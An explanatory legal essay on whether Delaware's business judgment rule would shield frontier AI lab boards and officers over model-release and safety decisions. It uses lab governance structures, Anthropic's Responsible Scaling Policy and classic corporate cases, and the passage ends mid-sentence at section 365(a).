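# Judicial deference to business judgment on AI safety and mission decisions

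## How frontier labs are organized and who makes their safety decisions

American courts seldom overrule the people who run a company. When directors have informed themselves, have nothing personal to gain and honestly believe they are serving the company, a judge will usually not review whether their decision was a good one. Lawyers call this presumption the business judgment rule. It developed around decisions about mergers, factories, executive pay and dividends. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known), must also decide when a model is safe enough to release, how much to spend on finding out, and which commercial plans can wait. The question is whether courts would defer to those decisions in the same way.

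Suppose a lab's safety team objects in writing that a nearly finished model needs more testing, but the chief executive releases it anyway because a rival is about to launch. Months later the model does serious damage, the share price falls, and a stockholder sues the directors and the chief executive. Before considering whether the release was reckless, the judge must decide whether the court should review that question. If the business judgment presumption holds, the suit normally ends on the written filings, before anyone testifies about the test results; otherwise, the court considers the safety evidence.

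Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes nearly the same scene for investors, in which the safety team wants more tests, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall for the quarter. Sharma focuses on company design, specifically who inside the firm can insist on a delay and whether the delay survives the chief executive's objection. A court reviewing the decision later needs to know who made it, what duties that person owed, and to whom. Much of this depends on the lab's legal form, which varies considerably between labs.

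### Directors, officers and stockholders

A corporation's stockholders elect its directors and vote on a short list of large matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter, but they do not run the business. Delaware's corporation law gives that job to the board of directors, which may either manage the company itself or oversee others who do. In practice the board appoints officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, to do the daily work. One person can be a stockholder, a director and an officer at the same time. Dario Amodei, for example, owns Anthropic stock, sits on its board and is its chief executive.

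Directors and officers control other people's money, so the law imposes fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. Care means gathering the important information and considering it before deciding. Loyalty means acting in good faith and putting the corporation's interests ahead of one's own. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2009 that officers owe the same duties as directors, which matters at companies where officers rather than the board approve most product launches.

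Directors do not owe these duties to the public. Someone who fears that a lab's model is dangerous but owns no stock in the lab has no fiduciary claim against its directors, and even stockholders face limits on when they may sue.

Disputes of this kind follow the law of the state that issued the company's charter, wherever the company has its offices. For most large American public companies that state is Delaware, and their charters or bylaws commonly send such suits to its Court of Chancery. That court has no juries. Its few judges spend most of their time on company law and explain their rulings in long written opinions, so that a lawyer can often predict fairly well how a merger dispute will go. Appeals go straight to the Delaware Supreme Court. A fight over a model release in San Francisco could therefore land before a single judge in Delaware who knows a great deal about boards and,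 quite possibly, very little about model evaluations. (Claims under consumer, injury or charity law are another matter. They can go to other courts, often in California.)

### The legal form of each lab

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since 2025, its business has been held in OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit corporation whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside profit. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, chiefly through its power to appoint and remove the Group's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to the arrangement. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering and said it had not decided on timing. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, described the company as still "technically"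 under the nonprofit's control and gave its valuation as $852 billion.

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but a trust and a group of founders have the role that a foundation has at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes this structure. The company filed it with the US securities regulator on October 26, as companies do before selling shares to the public. The charter commits Anthropic to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Three of the company's five classes of stock exist only to carry votes.

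| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total while Class F exists | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
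| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |

The trust and the founders hold different kinds of power, which should not be added together as shares of one vote, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trust picks most of the directors. The founders' single Class F share normally decides who fills the remaining board seats and nearly everything else that goes to a stockholder vote. Public investors get a say in those decisions when most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, because its votes then follow the split among Class A holders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the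 holding company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reported that the board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so an outsider could not replace the whole board in one election.

The trust has five seats, four of them filled as of late October 2026. Its trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial stake in the company. The trust is powerful on paper, but it works almost entirely by choosing directors. The S-1 expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI noted, so they cannot directly halt a release. People outside the trust may also be able to override it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described an original design in which a supermajority of stockholders could act against the trustees,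 with the required supermajority growing over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the new filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), shows that the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but had not used it in full by early October, shortly before the share sale. The trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-seat board, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust and the stockholders had therefore elected three directors each, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote.

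The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some of the usual requirements, including a nominating committee of independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee, KSL reported.

Anthropic's stock began trading on November 19, 2026, after the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each in the largest IPO in history. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, the price on the first day briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. Before then, the potential plaintiffs were mostly founders, employees, venture funds and business partners, but now anyone with a brokerage account can become a stockholder and so a potential plaintiff.

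Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have a simpler structure because they are ordinary business corporations, whose directors have no charter mission to weigh against profit. The founders of both companies hold shares with extra votes, which shields the companies from investor pressure. AI is also only one part of each company's very large business, so a model release that would be a major event at Anthropic may never come before Alphabet's board as a separate item.

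The last of the main labs is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which makes the Grok models. It started as a Nevada public benefit corporation, dropped that status in 2024, and became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in early 2026. SpaceX went public in June, raising $75 billion, after describing itself to investors as a space company with a focus on AI. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so a stockholder who objected to how it released a Grok model would argue under Texas law, and Delaware decisions would be at most persuasive authority.

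### Who signs off a release

A lab's charter determines who elects the board, but finding out who makes its safety decisions requires reading its internal policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a useful example because it names the people who make them. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026.

The procedure centers on a Risk Report, which covers the dangers of the company's models, its safeguards, and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the remaining risks. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticize. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They share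 the report and the internal feedback with the board and the trust only afterward, along with the decision.

The two officers cannot approve the report alone if an argument about what Anthropic calls marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed. This is the argument that a lab's own models add relatively little danger, given the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. In such cases, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

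Anthropic undertakes to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each new model, and to add a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves "relevant" deployment decisions. So the policy does not ordinarily call for a board vote on a release. The directors learn of the risk decision after two officers have made it, and a stockholder challenging that decision would have to start with the officers.

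The board still has a role. In late October, the members of its safety and risk committee were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The law professors Fan and Nguyen have argued that corporate law should require a committee of this kind at AI startups. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they choose. The board receives a quarterly summary of these reports, and prompt notice of any that the company has confirmed and that involve a material safety risk. The trust gets regular briefings. Since April 2026, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026), the trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

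How firmly any of this binds the company is less clear. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The February 2026 rewrite dropped a central promise to adopt safeguards that would bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now says it cannot promise this alone, because if a careful lab stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The policy keeps a narrower commitment that if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

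Sharma called the approval rules "substantive safeguards" but asked how the company would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the trust, and who ensures that the required approvals arrive before launch. The published procedure has no step for breaking such a deadlock.

### An invented lab and four decisions

The real labs differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to tell which difference would matter in court, so this section uses a fictional frontier lab, called the example lab. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, listed on a stock exchange and worth $500 billion, and the public benefit in its charter is the safe development of AI. It makes four decisions, which are also fictional.

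1. The early release: the lab ships a new model six weeks before testing ends, over a written objection from its safety team, in order to beat a rival to market.
2. The safety cut: having promised 20% of its computing power to safety research, the lab lowers the share to 4%.
3. The affiliate deal: the lab signs a $30 billion contract with a firm that its chief executive partly owns.
4. The withheld model: the lab decides on safety grounds not to release a finished model that would have earned $10 billion a year.

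Stockholders could sue for opposite reasons. One worried about safety would challenge the early release or the safety cut. One who invested for profit might accept both but be angry that the company withheld the model, giving up $10 billion a year, a large sum even for a company of this size. Either might object to the affiliate deal. The facts given don't establish what the directors knew at the time, including whether anyone showed them the safety team's objection, and a Delaware court's decision would depend heavily on that.

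## The business judgment rule and how it is overcome

What the directors knew matters so much because a judge starts from the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision served the company. A stockholder who sues has to disprove at least one of these. Otherwise the decision stands however badly it turned out, with a narrow exception for waste. If the stockholder succeeds, the directors must prove that what they did was entirely fair to the corporation and its stockholders, which is much harder than relying on the presumption.

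Lawyers separate the standard of conduct, which is how directors ought to behave, from the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies when someone sues them. *AI in the Boardroom*, a law firm's memo to directors (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026), gives the standard of conduct when it describes the duty of care as the diligence that a reasonably prudent person would bring to a significant decision. A Delaware judge reviewing the decision asks only whether the directors were grossly negligent, meaning that they were recklessly indifferent or acted beyond the bounds of reason. Directors can therefore fall well short of prudence, and be scolded for it in a judge's opinion, without legal consequence.

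A stockholder can overcome the presumption by showing that the directors were grossly uninformed, acted in bad faith, or had a conflict of interest.

### Deciding without the facts

Delaware courts have only once made directors with no conflict of interest pay damages for carelessness, in the 1985 case *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, according to Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, a teaching text that reprints the main opinions.

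Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a company that leased railcars, and was close to retirement. In September 1980, without telling his board, he proposed that the investor Jay Pritzker buy the company for $55 a share, when the stock was trading at about $38. Van Gorkom chose $55 by calculating what a buyer could finance with borrowed money, and nobody had estimated what the company was worth. Pritzker wanted an answer by Sunday evening. On Saturday morning Van Gorkom told his senior managers, nearly all of whom opposed the deal, and then met with the board. Most of the directors did not know beforehand what the meeting was for. He spoke for 20 minutes but did not explain how he had chosen the price, and the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study. After two hours the directors approved a sale worth $690 million. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was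 giving for the opening of the Chicago opera season, although neither he nor any other director had read it.

A divided Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent. Four of the outside directors were chief executives and the fifth had been dean of a business school, but the court judged them on what they had learned about this sale. It considered the information reasonably available to them on the day they voted, not what they found out over the next four months. Pritzker's deadline didn't excuse them either, because the company faced no crisis or emergency.

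A frontier lab's board could easily face a similar meeting, with a rival's launch date in place of Pritzker's Sunday deadline and a safety team in place of the unhappy managers. But Delaware's statute requires a board to approve a merger and does not require it to vote on a model release. The precedent has also weakened. According to Open Casebook, a Delaware court probably would not impose liability on the same facts today, because judges now apply the doctrine more leniently.

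### Bad faith and waste

The Disney litigation shows the business judgment rule applied more leniently. Disney hired the Hollywood agent Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995, dismissed him after 14 months and owed him about $130 million in severance. Stockholders sued in January 1997 and finally lost in June 2006, after a 37-day trial.

The shareholders argued that the compensation committee of Disney's board had approved the contract without understanding what an early dismissal would cost. The Delaware Supreme Court said a model committee would have had an expert prepare a spreadsheet showing the payout in every foreseeable case, had someone explain it to each member, and attached it to the minutes. Disney's committee had a summary of the terms and some calculations that two directors presented at the meeting, and not every member had seen a draft of the contract. The court called this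 well short of best practice but found no gross negligence, because the members knew roughly how large the payout could be.

The court also used the case to explain bad faith, which Delaware judges had until then left rather vague. Someone who sets out to harm the company acts in bad faith, but gross negligence alone does not qualify. The court also included conduct between the two, where directors know they have a duty and consciously disregard it. An earlier ruling in the case had described this attitude as "we don't care about the risks". The court's examples were acting for some purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law, and deliberately failing to act despite a known duty to do so.

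At an AI lab, this distinction separates directors who never thought to ask for the test results from directors who avoided asking because they suspected what the results would show. The two boards look the same from outside, so a plaintiff can tell them apart only with evidence of what the directors were thinking, such as emails, minutes or testimony. Most plaintiffs don't have such evidence when they file suit.

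A stockholder who cannot rebut the presumption can still claim waste. The plaintiff must show an exchange so one-sided that no business person of ordinary, sound judgment could think the company had received enough in return. The Disney plaintiffs also claimed waste, arguing that the contract gave Ovitz a financial incentive to get himself fired. The claim failed because the terms had the rational purpose of persuading him to leave an agency where he earned at least $20 million a year. Since almost any rational purpose defeats a waste claim, such a claim is very unlikely to succeed against a decision to launch a product.

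### How far the deference goes

Courts have deferred to business strategies that looked eccentric even at the time. In 1966 William Shlensky, a lawyer who owned two shares in the Chicago Cubs, sued to make the baseball team install lights and play at night (Wheeler 2025, *Supreme Court History*). Every other major league team already played night games. Shlensky thought they would bring in more money, but the owner, Philip Wrigley, believed baseball belonged in the daytime and worried about the neighbors.

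Besides calling the policy foolish, Shlensky alleged in his complaint, which the opinion on case.law summarizes, that Wrigley was acting on personal views unrelated to the good of the business, and that the other directors knew this and let him dominate them. An Illinois appeals court nevertheless upheld the dismissal of the suit in 1968. The judges suggested business reasons of their own, saying that a director might well consider the effect on the surrounding neighborhood and that the team's long-run interest might demand it. *The Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule*, a treatise chapter, finds this curious, because the case involved no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest and the court could have dismissed it without discussing the merits. The Cubs were a Delaware corporation, as Open Casebook's *Shlensky v. Wrigley* notes. American law schools still teach the case as the standard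 example of deference on strategy.

Shlensky helps the example lab most with the withheld model. The court supplied reasons why a board might forgo night baseball, and a court could surely do the same for a board that forgoes a dangerous product. The case also helps with the early release, because whether to launch before a rival is a question of strategy. Bafus and colleagues expect the rule to cover most decisions about AI strategy, although they warn that a board that pays no attention to the subject could count as uninformed.

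The Citigroup case of 2009 concerned risk and involved far larger sums. Stockholders sued the bank's directors over its losses on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. They put the bank's exposure at $55 billion, and the bank wrote off $18.1 billion in a single quarter. They alleged that the directors had ignored warnings, including the bankruptcies of mortgage lenders and a 2005 newspaper column by the economist Paul Krugman about a housing bubble. Chandler (2009), in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, dismissed every claim about the mortgage losses before trial. William Chandler was then the chief judge of the Court of Chancery and had also presided over the Disney trial. He let only one claim proceed, a claim of waste over the departing chief executive's exit package, which Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for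 Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009) valued at $68 million.

In the full opinion, published by Delaware Courts, Chandler wrote that the warnings showed at most that the directors had made bad business decisions. The bank's audit and risk committee had met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007, and the plaintiffs could not say what was wrong with its procedures. Taking a business risk and losing, even catastrophically, was not in itself misconduct. Chandler also refused to hold directors with financial expertise to a higher standard, although what a director personally understood could matter to a finding of bad faith. By the same reasoning, a machine learning researcher on a lab's board would face the same test as a retired banker, but would find it harder to claim not to have understood a warning.

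The Citigroup warnings were mostly public documents about the state of the market. A memo from a lab's own safety team objecting to a particular release beforehand would be far better evidence of what people inside the company knew. But it would still be a warning about business risk unless it also described something unlawful. Chandler deliberately distinguished business risk from unlawful conduct because directors have a separate duty to watch for fraud and crime inside the company.

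### Why judges defer, and who bears the loss

Judges and scholars usually defend the rule by arguing that judges lack business expertise, that hindsight misleads them, and that the threat of liability would stop directors from taking useful risks. All three arguments grew out of cases in which mainly investors stood to lose. The worst losses from a frontier model might fall on people who own no stock in the lab and have never used its products.

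The argument from expertise assumes that directors understand the decision better than a judge does. A 1996 Delaware opinion that Chandler quoted warned against second-guessing by "ill-equipped judges or juries", and a lab's directors surely do understand the market for AI models better than a judge. It is less obvious that they know more about the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon. They may learn about that risk from the same safety team whose memo the judge would read. Even directors who understand the danger perfectly have little financial reason to count the harm to strangers.

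Hindsight is as misleading when the victims are outsiders, and possibly more so, because a disaster with many victims will look foreseeable to nearly everyone afterward. Chandler argued that a huge loss may come from a bad assessment of risk or from a sound one followed by bad luck, and that a court can hardly ever tell which. An objection written beforehand is useful evidence because its author didn't know the outcome either. But a cautious safety team may object to many releases, most of which then go well, and the plaintiff will bring only the memo whose warning came true. A judge would need to see the team's other objections to know how much that one should have worried anybody.

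Losses to outsiders weaken the argument about useful risks more than the other arguments for deference. Stockholders can spread their money over many companies, so they want each company to take any gamble that pays on average. Directors would refuse many of those gambles if they might personally owe billions after a failure and would receive only a small share of the gains from a success. Deference keeps directors willing to take them. To use invented numbers, suppose that releasing a model six weeks early is worth $2 billion to a lab and carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs the lab $10 billion and everyone else $300 billion. The lab's expected loss is $0.1 billion (1% of $10 billion), so its stockholders come out $1.9 billion ahead on average. Outsiders have an expected loss of $3 billion. Leaving aside whatever users gain from having the model sooner, the gamble costs the world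 as a whole $1.1 billion on average, but it still makes financial sense for the stockholders. They also can't lose more than their shares are worth, however large the accident, because they aren't personally liable for the company's debts.

One might conclude that courts should drop the rule for such decisions. That alone would achieve little. A judge who stopped deferring would ask whether the release was fair to the corporation and its stockholders, and on these numbers it was a good bet for them. Any damages would normally go to the corporation. The harm to outsiders would count only to the extent that it came back to the lab as lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. (A public benefit corporation's directors do have to weigh the interests of people outside the company, but the statute gives them a form of deference there too.)

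The rule also protects cautious decisions. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) call AI safety "one giant negative externality", meaning a cost that a business imposes on others, and they think ordinary for-profit companies are badly suited to restraining themselves. But they also note that the business judgment rule gives safety-minded managers considerable room to consider social risks. If judges began to weigh the merits of releases, they would have to do the same for delays, and a stockholder angry about the withheld model could point to $10 billion a year forgone.

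### Why careless directors seldom pay

*Van Gorkom* alarmed corporate America, and the price of liability insurance for directors rose sharply. Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 with section 102(b)(7) of the state's corporation law. It lets a company include an exculpation clause in its charter, as is now standard, to free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law or improper personal gains.

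Where the charter has the clause, a court will dismiss a damages claim against directors at the outset if it alleges nothing worse than carelessness, even if every allegation is true. The Citigroup plaintiffs therefore had to allege specific facts pointing to bad faith, and could not. The Trans Union directors lost their case because they were grossly negligent, but at most listed companies gross negligence now has very little effect on what directors owe in damages.

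Section 141(e) gives directors a second protection. They may rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, from board committees, and from outside experts the company has chosen with reasonable care, on subjects they reasonably believe are within the expert's competence. In the Disney case, the compensation consultant did not attend the key meeting and two committee members had not read all of the written work behind the advice. The court still protected them because colleagues had told them the substance. Van Gorkom's directors were not protected when they relied on his 20-minute talk, because he was describing an agreement he hadn't read. The court held that reliance must be in good faith and not blind, and it expected the directors to ask questions.

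Directors could normally rely on a lab's internal risk report. The question is harder when employees disagree. If the safety team thinks a model might help someone engineer a pathogen and the head of sales thinks it won't, directors who side with the head of sales will struggle to show they reasonably believed the subject was within a salesperson's competence. If two groups of qualified researchers disagree, the board may side with either.

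Exculpation applies only to damages, so a court can still order directors to stop or reverse a decision. To win an injunction before a release, a stockholder would have to show a probable win at trial, harm that money could not repair, and a balance of hardships that favored waiting. The charter clause would be no defense, but the business judgment rule would still apply, so the stockholder would have to show that they could probably prove gross negligence or bad faith. An order delaying a product because the board had been careless would be new. When Delaware judges do hold up a board's plans, the case usually concerns a merger or a takeover defense, where they often apply a stricter test called enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors acted reasonably.

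Timing is another obstacle. Months pass between the signing of a large merger and its completion, and Trans Union's stockholders sued during that gap. A lab, however, can announce and release a model on the same morning. If the model runs only on the lab's own computers, a judge could still order the lab to withdraw it. Once the lab has published the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, that order would come too late.

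### Whether executives get the same protection

At a company with a procedure like Anthropic's, officers approve releases, so the protection officers get may matter more than the protection directors get. Officers' protection is weaker and less certain.

The leading case is *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), which held that officers owe the same duties as directors. Stockholders of a small Ohio bank holding company alleged that its chief executive and its treasurer had sabotaged a possible sale by withholding information from a bidder. The court let the claims proceed but added that the consequences of a breach might differ for officers and directors, because the law then allowed exculpation only for directors.

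The legislature narrowed that difference in 2022 by extending section 102(b)(7) to senior officers, including chief executives, finance chiefs and top lawyers. A company's charter can now excuse them from damages for carelessness, but only in direct suits, in which stockholders sue over an injury to themselves, such as misleading information before a merger vote. It cannot excuse them in suits by the company or in derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. A model accident that destroys a lab's value injures the lab first and its stockholders only through their shares, so the resulting suit will almost certainly be derivative. Exculpation will protect the directors in that suit, but not the chief executive as an officer. A head of safety may not be protected in any suit, because the statute does not list that office, although it also covers the highest-paid executives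 whom a company names in its securities filings.

Courts have not settled whether the business judgment rule covers officers. In *Van Gorkom* the court derived the rule from the statute that puts the board in charge of a corporation's business, which is an awkward basis for protecting officers, whom the board employs. Officers also work full time, know far more than directors do, and are the company's agents, whom the law ordinarily expects to use reasonable care. An argument for covering them is that a chief executive who fears ruinous liability will avoid worthwhile risks just as a director would. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and scholars that drafts model rules, includes officers in its version.

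The cases do not settle whether the rule protects officers. In the Disney litigation, the courts treated chief executive Michael Eisner's decision to dismiss Ovitz as an exercise of business judgment, but Eisner also chaired the board, and the trial judge had found that he acted carefully in any case. In 2012 a federal court in California, applying that state's law, declined to apply the rule to the former chief executive of IndyMac, a failed bank. Delaware judges generally use a gross negligence standard for officers' care, as they do for directors', so the dispute may change fewer outcomes than it appears to.

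### The early release, step by step

In the example, the lab's charter exculpates directors and officers as far as the statute allows, and the chief executive had no personal stake in the launch date. No law required the six weeks of testing that the lab skipped despite its safety team's objection.

The judge first needs to know who decided on the release. If the lab's rules left releases to its officers, the directors made no decision for a court to review, and the claim against them becomes one of failing to monitor. The Disney ruling supports this, since the full board had no duty to vote on Ovitz's contract when the company's own rules gave that job to a committee. This analysis therefore assumes that the chief executive recommended the release and the board voted for it.

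The stockholder would then argue that the directors were uninformed because six weeks of testing remained. But the law expects directors to have the material information that is reasonably available, and they could have gotten the remaining results only by waiting. Businesses constantly decide on incomplete evidence, and Chandler treated that as a reason for deference. Whether the directors were informed depends on whether they knew which tests were missing and roughly what those tests might have revealed. Getting to market before a competitor is an ordinary corporate purpose, which supports a finding of good faith. A waste claim would also fail, because the lab received something of value for the risk it took.

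On these facts, the directors would very probably win on the written filings. The chief executive, who had the safety team's view and a rational reason to override it, would probably win too. But without exculpation, a credible allegation of gross negligence could take the case against the chief executive to the exchange of evidence and perhaps to trial.

Suppose the board never saw the objection, although nobody hid it. It was reasonably available, because it was in writing, inside the company, and about the decision before the directors. If they asked about safety and an officer with the relevant knowledge honestly told them the model was ready, section 141(e) protects them. If they asked nothing and approved the launch after a short sales presentation, the meeting begins to resemble Trans Union's, and a judge might well find gross negligence. The directors would still pay nothing, because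 the charter excuses gross negligence. The stockholder could collect from them only by proving that they had deliberately stayed ignorant.

If the board did read the objection, discussed it for an hour and voted to release anyway, the stockholder's case is weaker. The discussion is the best available evidence that the directors were informed, and the duty of care does not require them to agree with their experts. This seems backward to most people, who would blame a board more for overriding a warning than for missing one. A judge who thought the vote reckless would need more evidence, such as minutes showing that the directors accepted the safety team's estimate of the danger and did not care. A well-advised board will ask for the objection, question its author and keep a record. These steps make a lawsuit easier for the board to win and may also improve the decision, though courts will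 not review whether they did.

The outcome changes most if the chief executive concealed the objection. The directors are then safer than in any other version, because they relied in good faith on an officer who misled them. The chief executive is in serious trouble. Officers owe the board the facts it needs, and deliberately withholding an important fact is a breach of loyalty rather than of care, so no charter clause can excuse it in any kind of suit. The board's approval may not help either. In *Mills v. Macmillan*, a 1989 takeover case, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to defer to a board whose executives had concealed a tip they gave their favored bidder. Those executives had a personal interest in the outcome, and it is less clear whether a court would go as far if the only motive was to ship first.

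Even then, the stockholder would have to show that the lie caused the loss. If the chief executive persuaded the judge that the board, racing its rival, would have launched even after reading the memo, the company might recover nothing for the accident.

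## Profit, mission and the balancing duty of public benefit corporations

The business judgment rule protects directors who honestly believe that a decision serves the company. Such a belief was easy to show for the early release, because reaching the market before a rival makes money. It is harder to show for the withheld model, where directors gave up profit for safety, and for the safety cut, where they put profit first at a company whose charter commits it to safety. Whether those decisions serve the company depends on its purpose, which differs between an ordinary corporation such as Meta and a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic.

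### What directors of an ordinary corporation must aim for

By 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a surplus of more than $100 million, but Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the stock, had stopped paying the large special dividends that other stockholders expected. He wanted to cut car prices and build an enormous new plant, and he talked openly about employing more people and spreading the benefits of industry. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% and had started a rival car company, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), Michigan's Supreme Court ordered the company to pay out about $19 million. It held that directors may choose how to make money for stockholders but may not replace that aim with another. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Judge J. Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery quoted its statement that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders." The Michigan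 court refused to block the new plant, however, because it didn't consider judges to be business experts.

Delaware's best-known equivalent involved craigslist, a website that publishes most of its classified ads for free. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned most of the company and ran it as a kind of community service. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in August 2004, according to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a case summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. In 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a poison pill, which makes it prohibitively expensive for an outsider to buy more than a set share of a company. They argued that eBay might buy the stock from their heirs after they died and turn the site into an ordinary money-making business. Chandler, who had decided the Citigroup case the year before, struck down the pill in 2010.

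In the Delaware opinion in *eBay v. Newmark*, Chandler wrote that because Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen a for-profit corporation, pursuing the interests of people other than stockholders "must lead at some point to value for stockholders." He added that "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." According to *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017), many commentators thought the decision settled that stockholder wealth is the only lawful aim of a for-profit company.

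The ruling was narrower. Chandler applied enhanced scrutiny to the poison pill because directors can use pills to protect their own positions. He wrote that under the business judgment rule, the court would not question a rational view of how charity or higher wages might eventually benefit stockholders. eBay did not challenge the free ads, and Chandler upheld a change to directors' terms that stopped eBay from electing a director on its own.

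Different kinds of stockholder in the same company may want different things. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (2013), the board had sold a software company in a deal that left the common stockholders with nothing. They would have received $2.1 million if the managers had not had a bonus plan tied to the sale. The directors had conflicts of interest, so they had to prove that the deal was fair. They succeeded because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale either. Later judges quote the case mostly for its view that directors should pursue the company's long-term value. The judge saw no reason to favor the next quarter, because a corporation can exist indefinitely and its stockholders cannot demand their money back. An AI lab's board can use this reasoning to justify caution, since the risk of an accident in three years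 counts against a launch today.

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to extend the duty much further. His complaint drew on leaked company documents, including research in which Meta had linked heavier Instagram use to worse body image in one in three teenage girls. He contrasted $5 billion of spending on safety with the $44 billion Meta spent on share buybacks in 2021. He argued that Meta's public investors are mostly diversified institutions, so when Meta profits by damaging the rest of the economy, they lose on their other investments what they gain on Meta. He concluded that Meta's directors should have to manage the company for the benefit of diversified investors.

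In the previous section's invented example, an early release was worth $1.9 billion on average to a lab's stockholders and cost outsiders $3 billion. If other companies in the same investors' portfolios bore more than $1.9 billion of that cost, the release would make those investors poorer overall. Under McRitchie's theory, the directors would then have a duty to wait.

Laster dismissed the suit. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that company, not as employees, members of the public or investors in other companies. He considered harm to outsiders a serious concern but thought state corporate law was a poor tool for reducing it. If Delaware tried to regulate such harm for the whole country, companies that objected could incorporate elsewhere. He also noted that investors who own shares in every competitor may be better off if the competitors produce less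 and charge more. A duty to diversified investors could therefore restrain competition among AI labs, whether or not it made anyone safer.

Directors of an ordinary corporation still have wide discretion to be cautious. Laster rejected the claim that a board focused on its own company must ignore society, since directors whose company becomes a pariah "will not be able to create durable long-term value." Alphabet's board could hold back a Google model because it expected lawsuits, new regulation, lost customers or an exodus of researchers. A judge applying the business judgment rule would ask only whether the board's reason was rational, not whether holding back the model was worth the lost sales.

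The board of an ordinary company cannot safely announce that stockholders will be worse off in the long run and that it accepts this for the sake of humanity. Ford and the owners of craigslist got into trouble partly because they were so frank about their motives. Most directors have lawyers who would advise them to cite stockholders' long-run interests, so the legal limit on generosity restrains what directors say about their reasons more than what they do.

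### Section 365, clause by clause

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 for founders who didn't want to rely on such explanations. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or soon will be. The ordinary corporate rules still apply to PBCs except where the PBC statute adds to or changes them. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit broadly enough to include a "reduction of negative effects" on people or communities, so preventing AI accidents qualifies.

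Section 365(a) sets the standard of conduct. It requires the board to run the company in a way that balances three interests:

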